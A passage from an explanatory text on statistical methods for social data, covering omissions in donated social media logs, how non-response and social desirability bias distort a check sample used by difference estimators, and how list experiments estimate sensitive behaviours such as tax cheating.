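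Donated logs can also have gaps, because researchers usually let people delete entries before handing them over. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* (2026) studied Germans recruited from an opt-in panel. In the first of two rounds, 297 of 2,318 social media users donated data, and 40 of the donors deleted something. They mostly removed comments, searches and lists of contacts. Nobody deleted their TikTok viewing history, which contains only links and times. Those who deleted parts of their Facebook data removed about 80% of the entries in the categories they edited.

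### Errors in the check sample

The difference estimator treats the check sample as the truth. If refusal to take part depends on the value being measured, the estimate will be wrong. Suppose 60% of a population value privacy, but they are half as likely as others to answer the survey. Only 43% of the respondents will then value privacy, and the estimator will raise the record's figure from 30% to about 43%. The standard error will still be around 1.5 points. Wei and Zhu warn that prediction-powered inference does not correct for non-response, and weighting adjusts only for traits the researchers measured.

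Even so, 43% is closer to the truth than 30%. A check sample improves on the record if its inclusion probabilities are less skewed, which a survey team can usually achieve by sending reminders and visiting homes.

Respondents may also give answers that make them look good (social desirability bias). Suppose 30% of people cheat on their taxes. A model predicts 28% from their private messages, but only 15% admit it in the survey. The estimator will adjust 28% to 15%, further from the truth. This is most likely to happen where people are more candid in private than with an interviewer, as Stephens-Davidowitz argued they are in Google searches.

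A list experiment can make it easier for people to answer a survey honestly. Researchers give a random half of the respondents a list of four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and ask how many are true of them but not which ones. The other half get the same list plus "I have cheated on my taxes". If the average count is 1.9 in the first half and 2.2 in the second, about 30% of people have cheated. Respondents reveal that they cheated only if all five statements are true of them.

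This method is less precise than a direct question. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points. A direct question to all 1,000 would have a standard error of less than 1.5 points.

The difference estimator can use this result, because the average error is the average of y minus the average of f. Doing so raises the estimate from 15%, the share who admit cheating, to the list experiment's 30%. But this works only for groups, because someone who answers "two" may or may not have cheated, so the list experiment can't show whether the model is wrong about that person. Hibbard's second agent could learn from a list experiment that too few of its models of people represent tax cheats, but not which models to change.
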